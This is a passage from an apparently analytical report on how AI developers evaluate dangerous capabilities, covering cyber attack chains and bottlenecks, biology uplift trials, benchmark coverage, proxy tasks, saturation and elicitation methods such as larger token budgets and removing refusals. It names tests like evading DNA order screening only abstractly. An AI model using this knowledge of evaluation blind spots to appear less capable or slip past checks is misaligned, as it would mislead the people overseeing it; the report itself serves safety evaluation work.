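A developer that uses the best existing model as its baseline can also miss uplift that accumulates across models. If each of five successive models improves an attacker's results by 20 per cent, the developer will find a small uplift every time, but the fifth model will leave the attacker about 2.5 times as effective as at the start. Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

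### Attack chains and bottlenecks

Developers usually list the pathways to harm by dividing an attack into the steps an attacker must complete, which security specialists call a kill chain. The forum advises them to begin with standard catalogues of attackers' methods and with past disasters such as the destructive malware NotPetya. For each scenario, developers specify the attacker, the vulnerability, the techniques, the steps and the likely damage. They then identify the bottlenecks, which are the hardest steps for the attacker, and concentrate their tests there.

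Google DeepMind based its 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence group. The researchers grouped these into seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service, and looked for the stages where AI could most reduce an attacker's costs. They then drew up 50 tasks, including gathering intelligence, exploiting vulnerabilities and developing malware.

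Because the tasks come from recorded chains, a reviewer can trace each one to a kind of attack people have attempted and look for stages that have no task. Evaluators can therefore measure coverage against a list of recorded stages, much as software testers measure it against a list of statements or branches. However, the list includes only what someone detected and recorded, and attackers at the time were using weaker models.

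Bottlenecks deserve extra tests because help with them can raise an attacker's chance of success the most. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice who reaches each one completes it with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.6. The chance of completing all five is the product of these numbers, about 1.5 per cent. If a model makes success at the second step certain, the chance rises only to 1.9 per cent. If it instead raises the probability of completing the third step, the bottleneck, from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance rises to 15 per cent.

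After that improvement, the third step is barely harder than the fifth, so evaluators need to look for bottlenecks again with each new model. They also need to look for them for each type of attacker. A state team may have no trouble with the third step but be short of staff, in which case a model that does routine work quickly would help it most. Evaluators would learn little about that kind of help from tests of the novice's bottleneck.

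The forum suggests testing whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. It advises developers to judge the five together because they can reinforce one another.

### Laboratory work and computer work

The stages of a biological attack include acquiring resources, producing the agent, weaponising it and deploying it. Researchers have run trials with human participants on different stages, with very different results.

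*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

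The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

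The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, which they had not planned, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

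In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large effect on work that people can do at a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They answered questions or wrote code for tasks drawn from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, typically did one task, either with or without AI.

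Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, above the experts' average of about 0.22.

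Both studies used models from the same generation, so better models cannot explain the gap. The difference in the type of work probably explains much of it, although the participants and the scoring also differed. AI's benefit also varied by task within the computer study. It gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed the step where AI would have helped most. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also make this result less reliable.

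An earlier pilot shows how hard it is to choose a suitable laboratory task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but describes only two successes.

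Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because a task that people can finish without AI leaves little room for uplift. Hong and colleagues' task was too hard, and hardly anyone in either group finished. The Los Alamos researchers suggest dividing the work into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers would then have results from every participant on every segment and could see where AI made a difference.

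### Finding the step that stopped people

Hong and colleagues' main result seemed to support the view that practical skill is the obstacle, since nobody can learn to handle cells from text alone. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One part of the DNA task, choosing the right fragments from a supplied set, requires only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the practical work looked like the bottleneck.

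Many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate for the practical step could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 per cent. The higher figure may overestimate the rate for novices in general, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work.

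The models had often given wrong advice on choosing fragments. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If bad advice caused much of the failure in 2025, the trial is weaker evidence about novices using current models than it seemed. An evaluator who had read only the main result might have concluded that the need for practical skill would protect against misuse for years.

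### Trials of whole plans and trials with experts

Another approach is to ask people to plan an entire attack on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 527 non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each participant played an attacker with an assigned background, motive and budget, and wrote a plan covering stages such as acquisition, production, deployment and avoiding detection. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

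The researchers defined "material uplift" in advance. At least one measure had to improve by 10 per cent of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The study, led by Amazon researchers, reports that the developer then added training data and content filters, and that the changed model no longer crossed the thresholds.

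A single overall score would have hidden differences between the four domains. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69 per cent of chemical cases and 68 per cent of radiological ones, but in only 19 per cent of biological ones. The chemical plans still did not meet the rule, so good instructions did not guarantee better plans. The study covers all the main stages of an attack, but only in writing, because nobody could carry out the plans. It also covers only one type of attacker, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded complete beginners and people with moderate or high skill.

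Trials with skilled people are rarer. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Leading experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic took the contrast as evidence that the model multiplies existing ability without replacing it. That supports Anthropic's judgement on CB-2. It also suggests that people who are already skilled are best placed to misuse the model, and the CB-2 judgement mostly leaves out their gains.

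Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists. A researcher who co-authored the larger one, writing for METR (2026), explains that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and that dual-use research needs more oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

### What a null result covers

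A finding of no significant uplift is evidence about the participants, working conditions and models in that trial. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a failed experiment. They could work only in scheduled four-hour sessions, with no study at home. A determined attacker would have more time and a stronger motive. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would first have to obtain without attracting attention. It is therefore unclear whether the trial understates or overstates how much AI would help a real novice.

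The models become outdated even faster. Four new frontier models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A proposal from METR is to run such trials about every six months and use them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. According to the proposal, this works only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a trial produces worrying results, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights.

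The value of a null result also depends on whether the trial could have detected the smallest effect that matters. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The observed rate was much lower, which left only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. At that rate, a trial would need about 45 people per group for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold increase in success, and about 440 per group for a doubling.

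In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose stricter standards for uplift trials. Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect of concern and recruit enough people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They should test people alone, the AI alone and the two together. If they find no significant difference, they should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to cause concern.

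Hong and colleagues' confidence interval roughly indicates what such a test would have found. Its upper bound was 2.62, so the data rule out a fivefold increase for these novices and models, but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as their example of the smallest effect of concern, which may be too lenient. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a threefold increase would probably matter too.

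Recent studies fall short of these standards in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could plan better with the Beam model than with the existing model Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that its results were not statistically significant, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A small sample and one extreme result cannot support that conclusion, because they leave the size of any uplift unknown.

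Gupta and colleagues had far more participants and fixed their rule beforehand, but the rule set a high bar for finding uplift. They required stronger evidence for each measure because they were testing many at once, a correction that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. They also counted a domain as safe if they found no significant uplift, which is more likely in a smaller study. A developer using the same rule could improve its chances of a clean result by recruiting fewer people. With an equivalence test, a smaller study would be less likely to pass.

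Vaccaro and colleagues' measure needs care when successes are rare. It divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, so it becomes infinite if someone succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it. They treat an infinite value as a sign that AI has made a new kind of attacker possible, but it can also arise by chance. If everyone in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' had a 2 per cent chance of success, with or without AI, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance that nobody in the internet group succeeded and at least one person in the AI group did.

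Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that significance tests suit these trials at all, because participants vary so much and the outcomes are hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people used the model at each step. The reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial supports part of their case, since the notebooks showed a bottleneck that could not be seen in the success rates. But observing ten people in detail cannot show how large an effect is, and a decision to release a model may depend on that.

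### Pathways missing from the list

None of these methods reveals an attacker or a step that the evaluators left off their list. The most common remedy is to ask outside experts. The forum recommends surveys and workshops, and Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security.

Experts can misjudge even familiar pathways. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The prediction for the AI group was several times the actual rate. Novices also found growing cells easier than the researchers had expected, and assembling DNA and producing virus particles harder. A bottleneck analysis based only on expert opinion might have led to tests of the wrong step.

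Governments could add attack methods that they keep secret, which would address the objection that Goemans and colleagues raised about public sources. A METR author hopes that government AI institutes will support more such partnerships on national security. Outsiders cannot check a secret list, but a developer could at least publish how many scenarios the government reviewers added and whether the model failed the tests for them, without describing the scenarios.

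Incident monitoring can reveal pathways that no expert suggested. The forum advises developers to update their threat models with incident reports and intelligence on how attackers use AI. This works well for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough that developers can learn from many small ones. Biological attacks are rare, so the first sign of a pathway missing from the threat model could be a catastrophe. Monitoring also misses attackers who are never caught, and these are likely to include the most skilled.

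Researchers can also imagine that an attack has already happened and work out how it came about. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Developers could likewise publish the less sensitive parts of their lists of pathways before a release and check each later incident against them.

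## Coverage of task types

After listing the attackers and pathways, evaluators still have to choose which types of task to include in the test. Suppose they give the model 300 multiple-choice virology questions drawn at random from a bank of 5,000. The score is good evidence of how the model would do on the other 4,700. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model can plan an experiment or find out why one failed, because the bank contains no tasks of that kind.

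Evaluators usually choose tasks that are safe, possible to grade and quick enough to run before a release, rather than drawing them at random, so their suites contain too many such tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes many life-science evaluations as limited to narrow domains or isolated skills, whereas researchers also have to reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next.

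### Blueprints and content validity

People who write professional exams have the same difficulty. An exam for laboratory technicians cannot include everything a technician does, and there is no source code whose lines the examiners could count. They start with a blueprint, a table of the subjects and skills the job requires, with the number of questions planned for each. An invented one for a 100-question exam might look like this:

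| | Recall facts | Plan the work | Interpret results | Fix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Copying DNA | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeping records | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In psychometrics, the study of measuring mental abilities, content validity is the match between a test and the domain it is meant to cover. It is the nearest counterpart to coverage when no code or specification exists. An exam of 100 recall questions could include all three subjects and still omit the skills that the blueprint assigns 85 questions, a fault called construct underrepresentation. A test can also measure something it shouldn't, as when candidates lose marks because the exam software is confusing. In an AI evaluation, this second fault could by itself produce a result that shows no dangerous capability, for example if the model knew the chemistry but could not open the image files.

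The numbers in a blueprint also record how much each part matters, which statement coverage does not. But they are people's judgements, and examiners usually ask a panel of experts to check the result. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed asking each panellist whether a question tests something essential to the job. His content validity ratio is (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2), where N is the number of panellists and n is the number who say yes. If 9 out of 12 say yes, the ratio is 0.5. However, the panel rates only the questions it is given, so all 100 recall questions could get a perfect ratio of 1 even though the exam contained nothing about fixing failures. Somebody also has to compare the whole exam with the blueprint.

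### Public benchmarks measured against the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) that developers should consider when they assess severe risks. This list could serve as a blueprint. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used it to measure what public benchmarks cover. They searched the published documents of five large developers for the benchmarks those developers use, then selected five of these benchmarks and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

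Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity that each question tested. Three language models labelled the same sample, and the one whose labels best matched the experts', Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled all the questions. Finally, the researchers decided which labels were relevant to each of the code's four main risks and added up the counts.

| Risk | Labels counted | Share of all questions | Largest contribution |
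|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using abilities harmfully (1,857) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) |

The three low figures are probably still too high. Only 31 questions directly tested offensive cyber skills, and only 17 tested chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. Most of the 813 misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. Most of the exam's questions are difficult academic problems that have nothing to do with harm, so the model may have been labelling the exam as a whole.

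The expert sample was probably too small to catch errors in the rarest categories. If the counts of 31 and 17 are about right, a sample of 597 would most likely contain no question of either kind. The total is also questionable, because the 115,700 questions attributed to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, match the exam's whole public download, which includes about 100,000 auxiliary training questions. The test on which developers report scores has about 14,000. Leaving out the training questions would at most roughly double the three low shares, so they would remain small.

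A more serious objection is that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well a risk has been tested. Before its release, GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. Adding that project to the 194,955 questions as a single item would raise the biological share by about 0.0005 percentage points. The collection's bias benchmark has 58,492 questions, so it would count 58,492 times as much as the project without being that much more informative.

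The study also barely covers private suites. For example, it found no questions on automated AI research, but OpenAI has a set of evaluations for AI self-improvement and used them to rate both GPT-6.2 models. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio's tests, but did not include these in the six. They acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations, but argue that tests outside the public record cannot help the public hold developers to account.

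Outsiders can check private suites only through what developers publish about them, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all the reports it compared were weak on giving examples of test material. Without examples, a reader may know that a suite contains a "troubleshooting" test but not what the model had to do in it. The count by Prandi and colleagues supports only the conclusion that good results on the usual public benchmarks are no evidence about these three risks. They suggest building a new benchmark based on the code's list, or a set of specialised ones for the largest gaps.

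### Smaller collections chosen by risk

A public dashboard from September 2026 shows how different the figures look when researchers choose benchmarks by risk. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the same four risks. They linked each benchmark to particular harms and those harms to the risks, so a reader who disagrees can see which link to dispute. They also removed near-duplicates and limited how many items each benchmark could contribute, so that no single large benchmark would dominate the count.

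Emmerson and colleagues ran each item in its original form, in four rewritten forms and inside a longer simulated scenario. These variations test the chosen items more thoroughly but do not add new kinds of harm. The researchers say that coverage is uneven across the four risks and that some harms may be missing. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Readers could also mistake a high grade for evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. The dashboard mainly grades whether a model behaves safely, so a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it can score well.

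According to *FUSE*, existing suites usually cover one stage of misuse each. Some test whether a model knows hazardous facts, some whether it refuses under pressure, and some how usable its answers are once it complies. They also use different models and scales, so nobody can combine their results. *FUSE* measures all three stages on the same models. It explicitly excludes long projects by autonomous agents, several agents working together, and physical work, so readers can tell that a good result on all three stages would not apply to an agent working alone for a week.

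### Several tests of one ability

A suite can contain many tests and still measure only a few abilities. If the same models pass and fail two tests, an evaluator learns little more from running both than from running one. Outside reviewers raised this objection when they found only about three distinct tests among Google DeepMind's eleven.

Evaluators can look for this redundancy by comparing scores across models. In *FUSE*, the correlations between the three stages ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 over twelve models, which suggests that no stage can replace another. But twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard approximation, the true value of the highest correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86.

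Scores on two tests can be highly correlated just because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores on a chess test and a tax-law test, for example, might rise together over several years of models, although the tests have little in common. An evaluator who dropped the tax test as redundant would miss a model trained specially on tax law. Evaluators can more safely drop a test if somebody has also read the tasks in both tests and judged that they require the same skills.

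Results for a single new model can show whether similar-looking tests measure different things. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra five sets of difficult biology questions. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions. Some of these differences may be noise, but they are a reason to keep more than one set.

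Some repetition is useful because if a cell of the blueprint has only one question, a wrong answer key could decide the result for that cell. The blueprint for the technicians' exam therefore has at least five questions in each cell. Together, the questions in a cell should still count as covering only one cell.

### What a proxy task can show

A suite can have at least one test for every part of the blueprint and still mislead if the tests are poor substitutes for the real work. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. Some evaluations add errors to published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find the errors. Success at this is not direct evidence that the model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

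Suppose a student's harmless bacteria will not grow. In the planted-error version, the text is known to contain a mistake, and the correct protocol may have been in the model's training data. In the laboratory, the protocol may be fine, and the cause could be an old batch of nutrient or a faulty incubator. Troubleshooting then requires asking what the student saw, judging which explanations are most likely and suggesting a way to tell them apart.

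A model could therefore find planted errors but be no use to the student, or overlook a wrong number in a long protocol but still ask the student good questions. A developer who treats failure to find errors as evidence that a model can't help the student must assume that the tested skill is necessary for the real task, an assumption Barnett and Thiergart want justified.

Multiple-choice questions have a different weakness, because a high score may overstate what a model could tell a user who has no list of options. Batalis asks her readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who cannot answer the first question can answer the second by elimination. A low score is better evidence of what a model cannot do. *FUSE* treats the multiple-choice score as an upper bound on what a model could recall unaided, so a model that does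 no better than guessing probably could not have produced the answers itself.

Questions can also contain clues that let a model find the answer without the relevant knowledge. SecureBio has an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test that makes such shortcuts harder to use. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on both versions, so shortcuts probably do not explain much of its score on the original.

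Test material can also be too tidy. Scientists select the clearest images for their papers, so a benchmark built from published figures over-represents clear images. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data instead, because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

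Evaluators can check a proxy by giving the same models a closer but still harmless version of the real task. For planted errors, they could use failed experiments from a teaching laboratory where staff had since identified what went wrong. If models that did badly on the planted errors also did badly on the real failures, evaluators could place more trust in low scores on the proxy. If even one model failed the proxy but diagnosed the real failures, they could no longer treat the proxy skill as necessary for the real task. Trials with human participants are a closer comparison still but cost far more.

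### The biology tests for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes biology evaluations for information, besides its tests for the High and Critical levels. The table lists, by task type, the tests of Astra that Turner and SecureBio describe.

| Kind of task | Test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer difficult questions | Five question sets | No experiment or user to respond to |
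| Predict an experiment's result | Bio-Probe | Only 21 results |
| Invent a computational method | EUREKA-Bench | Computer work only |
| Rebuild a published biological AI tool | ReproBAIT | The papers supply the idea |
| Run a long laboratory project | Sequitur Research's simulation | No physical work |
| Get round the screening of DNA orders | Advanced Screening Evasion | One step of a pathway |
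| Think of new biological threats | Questioning by two pandemic experts | Simple, open-ended prompts |

EUREKA-Bench partly addresses the problem of abilities that nobody has listed. The model develops methods for harmless prediction tasks, such as predicting how stable a protein is, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI included it because scientific creativity could lead to lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". Such a general skill could contribute to many threats, so testing it helps cover some that a list of known threats leaves out. It is still a proxy, because a model might be inventive in computational work but unimaginative about biology, or the reverse.

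The two pandemic experts tested the same kind of creativity directly, using a version of Astra without safeguards in a secure setting. They kept their prompts simple to imitate the early stages of a non-specialist's search, and concluded that Astra struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. Because they used simple prompts, their finding is weaker evidence of what Astra would contribute with an expert steering it.

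The laboratory simulation comes closest to covering a whole project. Astra had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no help after the start. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, so the test leaves out the improvised work that an attacker with little money would have to do. It also includes only the failures that its designers programmed, whereas real experiments can fail for reasons nobody has thought of. Tests that use planted errors have the same limitation.

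Some of these tests are also unlikely to change a decision. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and the laboratory simulation as exploratory, and it has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift in the simulation. Software testing has the same problem when a test runs code without checking its output. Such a test raises the coverage figure but fails only if the program crashes. Evaluators who report coverage of task types should therefore say for how many of them a bad result would have triggered a response.

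OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published for another model 18 days before the GPT-6.2 card, gives an idea of how the company usually tests troubleshooting. Of its eight biology tests, two have "troubleshooting" in their names, a third uses open-ended questions about protocols, four are prediction or screening tasks, and one tests knowledge. Judging by their names, troubleshooting is well represented, but a reader would need to see the questions to tell whether the faults in them resemble the ones that stop real experiments.

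### When models pass the hardest tasks

Suppose a suite contains ten tasks in order of difficulty. If a model passes the first six and fails the rest, its limit is probably near the sixth. If a later model passes all ten, evaluators call the suite saturated, because it cannot show where that model's limit is. The suite would then need harder tasks to cover the relevant range of difficulty.

Public tests of hacking skill have saturated quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on one test,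 ExploitBench, and 42.4 per cent on another, ExploitGym. Of the two, only ExploitGym would show that a much stronger successor had improved.

A perfect score on an evaluation does not show that a model falls below the next threshold. A developer that rates a model High and wants to show that it is not Critical needs tasks harder than those that established the High rating, and the model has to fail them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that its models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. OpenAI therefore placed them below Critical. Less than two months later, OpenAI concluded from tests on hardened targets that Astra had reached Critical. Tests of that difficulty could distinguish Astra from the GPT-5.6 models, but both would have received top scores on a suite that only tested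 whether they could find vulnerabilities.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models' biology results fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on those for Critical. Because OpenAI already treats the models as High, the fall matters little, and the rise on the Critical tests is more important.

Scores can also stop rising well below 100 per cent, and this is more dangerous because it looks like a limit of the model. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is a harmless example. In OpenAI's figures, adjusted for the length of answers, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' uses, the same two models scored 46.2 and 60.5. OpenAI believes the older test is approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which differences in score mostly reflect flaws in the questions or grading.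 Someone who saw only the older test would have concluded that the models had not improved.

The Virology Capabilities Test may eventually have the same problem. Astra's score is almost three times the experts' average, so comparing models with the experts no longer shows whether models are improving. If scores level off in the sixties, evaluators will need to find out whether the remaining questions are too hard for the models or have faulty answer keys. They could ask new experts to check the questions that every strong model gets wrong.

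Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but this changes what the suite samples. When its tests of disallowed content became saturated, OpenAI built new ones around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that error rates on the new tests do not represent ordinary use. A suite built this way samples the weaknesses of one generation of models, and the next generation may have different weaknesses.

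Measures of ability, unlike measures of coverage, are more useful without a fixed maximum because the tests last longer. SecureBio's ReproBAIT, for example, compares the performance of a model's version of a biological AI tool with the published performance of the original, so scores can exceed 100 per cent. A version of Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent across its tasks.

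Harder tasks usually take longer to write, run and grade, so evaluators can include fewer of them. A suite that replaced thousands of short questions with a few projects lasting weeks could measure stronger models but would cover far fewer subjects. Evaluators can keep the short questions and use the results to choose subjects for the long projects. If a new model improves sharply on questions about one field, that field is a good candidate for the next project.

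## Coverage of elicitation methods

A model's score depends partly on how the model is used. AISI measures the length of cyber task that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models covered in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this was about 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and about 14 hours at 50 million. If a developer published only the first figure, it would reflect the token limit as much as the model's ability.

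### What evaluators can vary

Computing budget is one of seven main methods of elicitation.

| Method | What the evaluator changes | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, examples and advice | Supplies missing facts and corrects misunderstandings of the task |
| Repeated attempts | Number of tries, and whether the model learns which ones failed | Reveals abilities that appear only occasionally |
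| Tools | Access to a command line, browser or specialist program | Lets the model act, look things up and check its work |
| Agent software | The program that runs the model step by step and manages its memory | Keeps long tasks on track, or distracts the model if the design is poor |
| Computing budget | Tokens, steps or time per attempt | Reveals successes that a small budget would cut off |
| Fine-tuning | Further training, for example on similar tasks or on using tools | Makes existing skills more reliable and may add new ones |
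| Removing refusals | Trained reluctance and separate filters | Separates what the model can't do from what it won't do |

Repeated attempts matter most for abilities that appear rarely. If a model solves a task in 5 per cent of independent attempts, a single attempt will usually miss the ability. The chance of at least one success is about 40 per cent in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 per cent in fifty. An attacker benefits from repeated attempts only if they can tell which one worked, which is easier with an exploit than with a laboratory procedure.

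*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much this feedback matters. The researchers let models submit up to 999 answers in each run and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer is the better way to estimate what an attacker could achieve if they can check answers, while counting only one is better if they have to trust the model.

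The methods also depend on one another. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a budget of 50 million tokens is of little use unless the agent software summarizes earlier work. An evaluator who raised the budget but kept unsuitable software might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

### How far scores rise

McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically allow with much larger ones. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks.

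| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
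| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 per cent. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget 600 times as large still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it is less certain than the others.

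In cybersecurity, evaluators have yet to find the point where a larger token budget stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and every model was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The study suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a dangerous capability threshold.

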